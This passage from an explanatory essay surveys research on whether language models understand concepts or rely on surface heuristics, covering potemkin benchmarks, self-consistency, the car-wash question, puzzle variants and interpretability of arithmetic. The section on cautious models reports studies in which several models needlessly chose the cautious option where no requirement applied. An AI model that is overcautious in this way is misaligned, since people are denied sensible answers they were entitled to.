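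One online critique of the study mistakenly halved all three rates, which would mean that models failed only a fifth of the generation and editing tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues state that they rescaled the classification values, and the detailed results confirm that they did not rescale the generation values. Each model wrote one example for each of 12 literary techniques, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's potemkin rate on these was 0.42, or 5 failures out of 12. Halving that rate would give 2.5 failures, which is impossible. The models therefore did fail 40% of the generation and editing tasks, and their raw error rate was lower on classification.

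A model can fail these tasks even if it understands the concept. One game theory task asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Sometimes the table also could not repeat a number. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game theory generation task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed two out of nine. Someone who understood Pareto optimality could still make a mistake while keeping track of the table's eighteen numbers.

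The labels for psychological biases are also doubtful. Mancoridis and colleagues took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had three psychologists judge whether each poster showed a given bias. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and guards her phone. The psychologists had to judge whether this was "naive cynicism", the tendency to see selfish motives in others while considering oneself objective. A two-to-one vote was enough to set the label, so a model that agreed with the third psychologist would have been counted as producing a potemkin.

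Models got 31% to 41% of these classifications wrong. But when the models wrote their own examples of the biases, psychologists rejected at most 27% of them, and none of Claude's. I would expect this of someone who knows the clear cases and disagrees with others about the unclear ones, as people do. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites decades of psychological research showing that people differ markedly in how they define concepts and in what they count as instances.

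Ambiguous examples cannot explain the whole result. In the game theory examples, which economics PhD students wrote, the payoffs determine the right answer. Six of the seven models still misclassified 18% to 27% of these examples, and DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9%.

### Would people do better?

Mancoridis and colleagues did not test a group of people on their tasks. To show that the tasks weren't too hard, they presented a selection of errors that people who understood the concept would be unlikely to make. These errors were chosen for being strange, and they don't show how often a person who can define the concepts would fail to apply them.

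Guesses about human performance can be badly wrong. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examined a claim that models lag behind people at understanding very simple statements. It concluded that the earlier work had overestimated people and underestimated the models, and that people and weaker models had trouble with the same kinds of questions.

People also memorise definitions. A student can learn that a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, yet be unable to find one in a table of payoffs. If such students exist, F_h contains interpretations that accept the right definition and get the cases wrong. The definition is then not a keystone, and a model that gives it correctly but fails to apply it is failing in a way that a person could too.

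Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this. They say we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we see the student apply it a few times. So they simulated stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications, and checked whether the model then got ten more classifications right. The extra questions helped only modestly. However, ten in a row is a demanding standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would manage it only about 35% of the time.

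These objections seriously weaken the claim that no human would give such a combination of answers, but they do much less to weaken the finding that models can define concepts they can't reliably use. Understanding a concept, as defined earlier, requires drawing the conclusions it supports in new contexts. A student who can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one doesn't understand the concept either, even if many students are like this.

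### Models that reject their own answers

A model can also fail by contradicting itself, which researchers can detect without deciding which answer is right. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7+8 but "False" when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model endorses its own output. A model that called every answer correct would pass this test, so for some tasks they also asked for deliberately wrong answers, which a consistent model should later reject. For other tasks, they asked the model to choose between its own answer and an alternative, presented in random order.

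GPT-4 was consistent about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its consistency was 95% on general knowledge questions but only 52% on a task with conflicting instructions. Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own answers that it had endorsed. Its consistency rose from 60% to over 90%, and its answers became more accurate, even though the training used no labels showing which answers were correct.

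*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed a more general explanation. People nearly always have to understand something before they can produce expert work on it, while models learn to produce such work directly and may understand it less well than their output suggests. The researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with paid online workers on 13 sets of language tasks, such as continuing a dialogue. On 10 of the 13, at least one model beat people at writing an answer but did worse at picking the right answer from a list.

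The size of this gap depends on the other answers in the list. GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a document 100% of the time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes the same point about factual questions, noting that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

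The 2023 study also asked models about texts they had written themselves. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years "sketching designs" for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design. People answered questions about the models' texts more accurately than the models did. But the researchers assumed without testing that people would answer almost perfectly about their own texts, so this part of the paradox also lacks a full human baseline.

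Mancoridis and colleagues applied the idea to their 32 concepts. Nine models each wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then judged each text in a separate query. The researchers again doubled the error rate to get an incoherence score. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, for a score of 0.64, and the reasoning model o3-mini did so less than 2% of the time, for a score of 0.03. The average score was 0.22. The framework of interpretations doesn't easily account for these contradictions, because an interpretation assigns each text a single verdict and in these cases the models gave two.

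Some of the texts state the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a record of the benchmark's questions and results, includes a game that GPT-4o wrote as a non-example of iterated dominance, a way of simplifying games by removing bad strategies. GPT-4o analysed the game correctly and ended by stating that it was a non-example. When GPT-4o was later asked whether the text was an instance of iterated dominance, it answered incorrectly, possibly because it took the question to be whether the text was about iterated dominance.

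The same feature makes it easy for a model that reads carefully to score well, since it can match its earlier answer by finding the label in its own text. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote a long account of "demanding bias", which isn't among the 32 concepts and doesn't appear to be an established bias. It then classified that account as an instance of demanding bias, and this is recorded as correct.

### An automated test

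Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a test that needs no human labels. It starts with a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its answers. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error, which it should mark as wrong.

In one case, Claude correctly identified people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents as second cousins. It then asked itself how you are related to someone if your dad's grandpa and their mom's grandpa were brothers. It answered "third cousins", which is correct because you would share great-great-grandparents. But when Claude graded the answer, it marked it wrong.

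The overall rate was 0.62. This figure is again doubled, so models disagreed with the expected grade about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. They argue that an unexpected grade means the model misunderstood the concept either when it answered or when it graded, and that the test misses every case where the model made the same mistake twice.

I would not rely on the term "lower bound". The argument counts every mistake as a misunderstanding, even an arithmetic mistake or a failed attempt to add an error. The grading instructions also told the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including its reasoning, so the model could reject a correct answer that was badly explained. The argument also applies only to the 31%, not to the doubled figure.

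### Why do reasoning models agree with themselves and still fail?

DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are useful to compare because DeepSeek built both from the same base model and trained R1 extensively in reasoning. Lower rates are better on every measure, and the rates for classifying, self-grading and the automated test are doubled.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.57 | 0.47 |
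| Generating | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Editing | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Self-grading | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Automated test | 0.38 | 0.50 |

R1 contradicted itself much less, but it was no better at generating examples and was worse at editing them. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. Although o3-mini was far more consistent than GPT-4o when grading its own answers, it scored 0.66 on the automated test, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o.

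Part of the explanation is that a model can agree with itself and still be wrong. The person who believes haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would write a 5-8-5 poem, call it a haiku, and get a perfect score when grading their own work. A chain of thought lets a model reread its text and notice the label, but it doesn't supply a correct interpretation if the model lacks one.

Reasoning should help most when the answer can be worked out. In classifying game theory examples, R1's rate was 0.18 and V3's was 0.47 (lower is better). For psychological biases, R1 did slightly worse than V3, at 0.82 against 0.70. The answers there depended on how three psychologists voted on Reddit posts, which a model cannot calculate.

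The automated test may be unfair to reasoning models. Each model writes its own questions, so one that writes harder questions will look worse. A model that reasons at length also has more chances to find a fault in an answer. Both explanations are guesses, and neither would account for R1's poor editing. But on literary techniques, R1's editing failed 7 times out of 12, compared with 3 for V3, and the difference could easily be partly luck with numbers this small.

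### Do newer models still do this?

None of the eleven models in the Stanford record was released in 2026, so all are old by the standards of December 2026. The closest follow-up, *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. It replaced textbook concepts with puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

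Beger and colleagues asked the models to use each rule in five other ways: write it as a computer program, tell valid pairs from invalid ones, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On 400 public puzzles, the models solved 63% to 89% in the usual format, but passed all five other tests on only 21% to 58%. The drop for individual models ranged from 25 to 52 percentage points. On 50 new puzzles, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

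Some of the drop is inevitable because a model has to pass five tests instead of one. Beger and colleagues checked this with 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests once. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different tests again, and in 20.2% when given the same test five times. Without the test that involved inventing pairs, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On these puzzles, most failures look like ordinary unreliability rather than an inability to use the rule in a particular way. But the check probably understates the problem, because it excluded every puzzle where GPT-5.4 had initially failed one of the tests.

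Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but got another test wrong, its answer matched the program's output only 21.1% of the time. A low rate is expected, because a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer, but it does show that most of these errors did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule. However, the models took each test in a fresh session, without seeing their programs, so they had to infer the rule again each time. Results also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were in both groups.

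As with the original benchmark, nobody has measured how people would do. The team kept a new puzzle only if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual format, which doesn't show that those colleagues could have passed the other five tests.

### Knowing and doing

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. On the SimpleToM benchmark, a Llama model identified characters' mental states 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time when it had to use them to predict or judge behaviour. On another benchmark, OpenToM, the largest gap for any model was 8.5 percentage points, so a gap on one test is weak evidence about the ability in general.

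In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models played sellers in a simulated market. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy roughly 30% of the time but carried one out in 1 of 135 cases. The newer GPT-5-mini did better, and in one version of the experiment it carried out correct strategies as often as it described them (25.9%).

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not use it unprompted, or it may represent the relevant information without that information affecting what it does. Prompts that make a model consider the other player before acting improve its play, which suggests that some models have an ability they don't use unprompted. Similarly, the model in the La Paz example accounts for air pressure only after a hint.

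To find out whether a model's representation of another player's beliefs normally affects its choices, researchers would have to alter that representation during a game and see whether the model plays differently. Better prompts cannot show this. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests using Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, but reports no experiment of this kind so far.

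## Which changes to a question expose a heuristic?

A perturbation test makes one change to a question and checks whether the model's answer changes when it should and only then. If the question asks at what temperature water boils in a kitchen in La Paz, moving the kitchen to another street should not change the answer, but raising the air pressure in the kitchen to sea-level pressure should. A model that relies on a heuristic may get the original question right, but its answer will change when only the surface cue has changed, or stay the same when something important has changed and the cue has not.

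A good test includes changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that shouldn't. A model that always answered "below 100 °C" would be right about every street in La Paz and wrong only about the sealed kitchen. Each change should also leave the question about as hard as before, or a failure might only mean that the new version was harder.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) uses "robustness" for cases where a model seems to do well but minor variations disrupt its performance. The survey lists many such variations, including changes in the order of the information, the framing of the question and irrelevant details. Instability alone doesn't show what a model was relying on. To find out, researchers have to vary the suspected cue separately from the fact that should decide the answer.

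### Fifty metres to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should they walk or drive? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

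The obvious suspect is a rule that short distances mean walking. To test this, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres in seven open models. They also asked about going out for coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. The models had to answer at once, without a chain of thought, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers at each distance *d*:

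s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means that the model prefers walking. If a model had grasped that the car must be at the car wash, its score would be negative at every distance. Instead, the scores for the car wash followed roughly the same curve as the scores for coffee, only lower:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

where δ was between −10.1 and −2.0, depending on the model. The models treated the need for the car as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. Qwen3-4B, for example, began to prefer driving at 10 km for coffee and at 1 km for the car wash.

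Only GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six wordings of the original question, but its curve had the same shape as those of the other models. It preferred walking so weakly, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, that a small influence was enough to make it choose driving. Anyone who asked only the original question would have concluded that this model understood the problem.

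Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the question. In the six models that recommended walking, changing the distance to 100 km had 8.7 to 38 times as much effect as changing the goal to buying a coffee. But 100 km is an extreme distance, and with vaguer replacements the ratio was 1.2 to 19. They therefore draw only a qualitative conclusion from these figures and rely on the curves for their main argument.

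To see how common such errors are, the researchers built the 500-question Heuristic Override Benchmark and tested 14 models on it. In 142 of the questions, a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price conflicts with an unstated requirement. The models averaged 84.2% accuracy on these, but only 61.5% when the requirement was that something had to be present, like the car at the car wash. On 19 scenarios with several versions, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 84.3% as the researchers weakened the cue.

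### Models that are too cautious

A model can get the car wash question right by always recommending the car. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a tiny edit reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp, which can be carried. Volunteers checked that people agreed on both answers. The table gives the share of trials in which a model chose the more cautious option, such as driving. A model that ignored the requirement would score 0 in the last column, and a perfect one would score 100. Some differences are off by one because of rounding.

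| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

All ten models in this test were needlessly cautious more often than they missed a real requirement. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it ranked only fourth when both halves of each pair were counted. The human score is somewhat inflated because the same people's ratings determined which pairs were kept.

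The original failure still occurred, though. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46% of the time.

Graders can make the same mistake as the models. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers using notes that described the requirement. When the requirement no longer applied, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no errors without the notes.

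### What does prompting repair?

If a hint fixes the answer, the model may have had the knowledge and failed to use it. Li and colleagues added a clause that stated the requirement, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. Compared with an equally long clause about the couch's fabric, this raised the share of right answers by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B. These three models had missed requirements most often, and the others gained at most 7 points.

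General advice did much less, whether it was to think step by step, to list the conditions that had to be true, or to break the goal into steps. Four models were tested with each of these three prompts, and only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved the difference score, by 4 points. With another prompt, models had to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. This made DeepSeek-R1 choose the cautious option 31 points more often when there was no reason for caution.

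On the larger benchmark, prompting Llama 4 Scout to list conditions lowered its score from 66.9% to 57.0% on questions with a hidden requirement, the ones the prompt was meant to help with. Its overall score still rose from 51.2% to 57.8% because it did better on questions without a hidden requirement.

These results don't settle whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The clause about the couch supplies the relevant fact, so a model that then answers correctly may not have known it before, though that is hard to believe of a fact as ordinary as the weight of a couch. The general prompts add no facts, so they are a better test of whether models have knowledge they don't use. But some of the models rarely missed a requirement in these pairs, so there were few errors for the prompts to correct. A clearer answer would require separately measuring what the models know.

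### Which river is longer?

In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models to compare pairs of things by a numerical property, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and asked for each number in separate prompts. The questions covered ten subjects, including the heights of buildings and the heat of peppers. When asked which river is longer, a model that used its own numbers would choose the one for which it gave the greater length.

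The models' numbers implied the right answer substantially more often than the models gave it when asked to compare. The two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but did worse on the comparisons, so they clearly weren't using what they knew.

Lehmann and colleagues studied three surface cues: which item the question mentioned first, which was more famous, and which was more closely associated with words such as "longest". These cues often point to the right answer. Mount Everest, for example, is famous partly because it is the tallest mountain. They therefore selected comparisons in which each cue was right half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers. Item order had the largest effect. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured.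 Fame raised accuracy by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.25, and word associations by slightly less.

The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to predict each choice from these cues alone. For the smallest language models, it predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. The comparison favours the regression a little, because the researchers fitted it to each model's past choices and did not fit the prediction from the numbers. The result is still striking, because the regression had no information about rivers.

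Models with 32 billion parameters, by contrast, tended to follow their numbers when the numbers were accurate and far apart, and fell back on the cues when the numbers were unreliable. This can be sensible, since someone with only a vague idea of how long two rivers are might reasonably guess that the more famous one is longer. Order also influenced every model, but relying on it can't be defended in the same way because it has nothing to do with length.

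Letting the Qwen3 models write a chain of thought raised their accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points and raised the agreement between their choices and their numbers by about the same amount. Agreement was still far from complete, partly because the numbers in the chain of thought sometimes differed from those the models gave when asked directly.

### The same puzzle with different numbers

Suppose Alice has four brothers and two sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is three, because Alice is also his sister. He always has one more sister than Alice does, however many brothers there are. Changing the numbers can change the answer but not the reasoning or the difficulty.

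Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found that small changes to the numbers in a question could greatly change a model's accuracy. GPT-4 almost always solved one version of the question but almost never solved another. Averaged over four versions, GPT-4o scored 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, while most other models scored below 40%.

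The models could do the puzzle's steps separately. Even those that had scored close to zero on the original puzzle did well when asked how many girls the same family had in total, a question that has the same answer and also requires counting Alice. It is unclear what rule the models were following on the original puzzle. If their rule had been to leave Alice out when counting sisters, they would have been wrong every time, whatever the numbers.

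Once a puzzle is public, a model may score well on it because it was trained on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the Alice puzzle and solved it almost perfectly, even with Bob in place of Alice. It did badly on a similar, unpublished puzzle that included both Alice and Bob. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the original puzzle, it showed the same pattern. This shows how training on a puzzle could look like a general ability, though it doesn't prove that Claude had trained on this one.

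Reasoning models did better, but many were still erratic. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, compared with 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. The scores of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged over 70% across three puzzles. All of these models are from 2024 or 2025, and the study used only a few versions of each puzzle.

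GSM-Symbolic, a well-known 2024 test, also used templates to make new versions of school maths problems. It is now mainly of historical interest. Nezhurina and colleagues argue that it never showed a breakdown in strong models, because GPT-4o handled the variations well.

### Right answers from the wrong rule

Researchers can also ask a model for the rule behind its answer, then work out which change would break that rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute (2025) did the first part in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 puzzles from ConceptARC. These use coloured grids like the puzzles in ARC, but are simpler, and each is about a basic concept such as "inside and outside". The team tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and compared them with people who had solved the same puzzles.

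When the models received the grids as text, with a number for each colour, o3 solved about 76% and people solved 73%. But about 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The comparison with people is imperfect because they saw pictures instead of numbers, and about 19% of their correct answers came with no rule that the researchers could classify.

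One puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the least common values, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and gives the correct answer, but the numbers are arbitrary labels for colours. In the row 2, 5, 8, the rule would correctly pick 5. If the middle colour were relabelled 9, the rule would pick 8, although the same colour was still in the middle. The team reports preliminary evidence that models rely too heavily on the standard numbering in two related benchmarks.

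A much bigger change is to show the models the puzzles as pictures, which is how people saw them. The accuracy of o3 with programming tools then fell to 29%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles. The models had trouble reading the pictures and often got the grid size wrong, so many of these failures came from poor vision rather than a shortcut.

People also make mistakes that look like a lack of understanding. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, gave models and people questions about everyday situations. Models were sometimes right for the wrong reason. At other times they made seemingly catastrophic mistakes because they pictured the situation wrongly, often in the same way people did. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that some tests of human understanding may not measure what psychologists thought they did.

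### When the problem only gets longer

Making a problem longer also tests whether a model has learned a general rule, since someone who can count to 50 should be able to count to 500. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan had over a hundred versions of language models count repeated symbols, such as a series of "a"s separated by commas. Each model counted reliably up to some limit, then abruptly began to guess, often choosing round numbers such as 500 or 1,000.

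A limit doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, since most people would lose track of several hundred identical letters if they couldn't point at them or make marks. Better evidence is that changing the letter or the separator moved the limit for several models, even though the rule for counting is the same for every letter. Sometimes the limit moved with little change in the number of tokens. Reasoning models could keep a written tally, but they often used several times as many tokens for little or no improvement. Dai and Fan think the models use a limited set of internal states, much like counting on fingers.

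The best-known dispute over longer problems is about *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025). They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks need 255.

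Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond a certain size both scored almost zero. As reasoning models approached that size, their chains of thought became shorter, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

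Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that long solutions can exceed a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows for a Tower of Hanoi solution with 12 or 13 disks. Models sometimes stopped earlier, and their output gave brevity as the reason. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. In this puzzle, actors and their agents must cross in a boat, and no actor can be with someone else's agent unless their own is there. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat for three, yet models lost marks for not finding a solution. When Lawsen asked several models for a program to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct, though there were few trials.

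Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. But they replied that models were already failing at eight disks, usually around move 40, even though a full solution would take only about 2,500 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found no cut-off answers when it repeated the Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models.

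The output limit therefore doesn't explain the failures on medium-sized towers, but occasional mistakes might. A model that made each move correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would finish all 255 moves only about 8% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when they removed the randomness from how it chose tokens, but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because a model can make mistakes without randomness. A model that can write a correct program has some grasp of the solution, even if it can't carry out hundreds of moves without error.

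Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but it usually went wrong after about four in the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11. The length of the solution can't explain this. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. If so, the failure is what we would expect from models that rely on familiar patterns.

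All of these models are now old. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a training quirk in obsolete models. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. The article gives no test results to support these claims. Kambhampati agrees that newer models seem to handle longer problems, but thinks that most of the time they are probably still not learning the algorithm.

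*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine kinds of puzzle and included GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking. Both models are older than GPT-5.5, so the paper doesn't test Bubeck's claim. A good retest would include the river crossing with three pairs, whose solution is short enough that length can't explain a failure. It would also need new puzzles with the same structure, because the originals have been public since June 2025 and newer models may have trained on them.

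## What do studies of a model's internal workings show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers, and a heuristic can produce the same answer as understanding the subject. Researchers can also study how a model arrives at its answer, because they can read and change any number it computes. In the field of mechanistic interpretability, researchers use these numbers to try to explain how the model works.

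Suppose researchers want to know whether a model uses air pressure when it predicts the thermometer reading in La Paz. They first look for a part of the model whose activity differs between high and low pressure. Then they ask the question again, but overwrite that part's activity with the activity it had for a kitchen at sea level. If the model now answers 100 °C, the part helps to produce the answer. If the answer stays the same, the part may only reflect air pressure without affecting the answer. Another part may also carry the same information, so an unchanged answer is harder to interpret than an answer of 100 °C. Jang and colleagues ran experiments of this kind when they swapped hidden states.

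### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out a network's entire method of calculation. They trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. One way to do this sum is to turn a clock hand. Nine hours is 270° and five hours is 150°, which add up to 420°. That is one full turn plus 60°, which puts the hand at two o'clock.

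The networks had learned to add like this, with 113 positions on the circle instead of 12. They represent a number *a* by the cosine and sine of the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number that sets how far each step goes round the circle. Trigonometric identities then give the angle for *a* + *b*. Each possible answer *c* gets a score that behaves like

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is right. With *k* = 1, the competition is very close, since an answer that is off by one scores 0.998. With *k* = 40, each step turns the hand by about 127°, and the same wrong answer scores −0.61. The networks combine several values of *k*, between three and eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), so the right answer stands out clearly.

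This method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs not in the training data. Nanda and colleagues confirmed it by deleting parts of the signal and checking the effect on the answers.

At first, the networks memorised the sums they were trained on instead of using this method, and they failed on other sums. They got the others right only much later, a delayed success known as grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. The change looks sudden from outside, but Nanda and colleagues found that the circular method had been growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers, and that training later removed those answers.

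### A bag of heuristics

Large language models learn arithmetic mostly from ordinary text, and they seem to do it differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced each component's activity, one at a time, with its activity on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". A component mattered if this made the model less likely to answer 158 or more likely to answer 38. In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons in each later layer (1.5%) were enough to produce the right answers.

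The researchers could identify the pattern that 91% of these neurons responded to. One neuron was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range.

Several of these neurons together could do the subtraction, though none could do it alone. For example, the neuron for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 candidates. A hypothetical second neuron that favours answers ending in 8 would reduce them to 158, 168 and 178, and a third that favours answers between 120 and 160 would leave only 158. In the model, neurons raise the scores of some answers instead of ruling others out, so the model chooses the answer with the most support.

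To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that responded to one pattern. This lowered accuracy more on problems that fitted the pattern than on other problems. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other neurons still supported the right answer, which partly explains why it didn't fall further.

The models also made mistakes that an exact method would not make. When Llama 3 8B got a problem wrong, the neurons that responded gave slightly less support to the right answer than when it got one right. The researchers had suspected that too few neurons responded to the problems it got wrong, but more responded to those than to the ones it got right.

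These studies do not show that only small networks learn real methods. Nanda and colleagues' networks trained on a single kind of sum, and later work on modular addition found that different training settings could produce different mechanisms. The language models were also at a disadvantage because they received 226 as a single token, while the method children learn works digit by digit. A model that receives each digit separately might learn something closer to that method. The two mechanisms also share some features, since other researchers have found repeating patterns related to those in the circular method in language models that do addition. Nikankin and colleagues consider these patterns only part of the explanation.

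### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found a similar mixture of methods in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They studied it using a second network that imitates parts of it. The second network is easier to interpret because its components, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas. The researchers used this network to form hypotheses about how Claude reached an answer, then tested them by altering the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

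Claude completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". This is a two-hop question, but Claude could have used a shortcut, since Dallas and Austin often appear together in text.

Lindsey and colleagues found active features for Texas and replaced them with features for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still said Dallas. A direct link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, but Claude does have such a link and uses it alongside the Texas step.

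Another prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude suggested visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia. The prompt never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but features representing it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts. On similar cases, the team found that the model used many heuristics in parallel, some more medically sound than others.

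### An addition method Claude doesn't describe

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in two ways at once. One estimates the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits to find that the answer ends in 5, because 6 plus 9 is 15. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Combining the two results gives the exact sum whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart.

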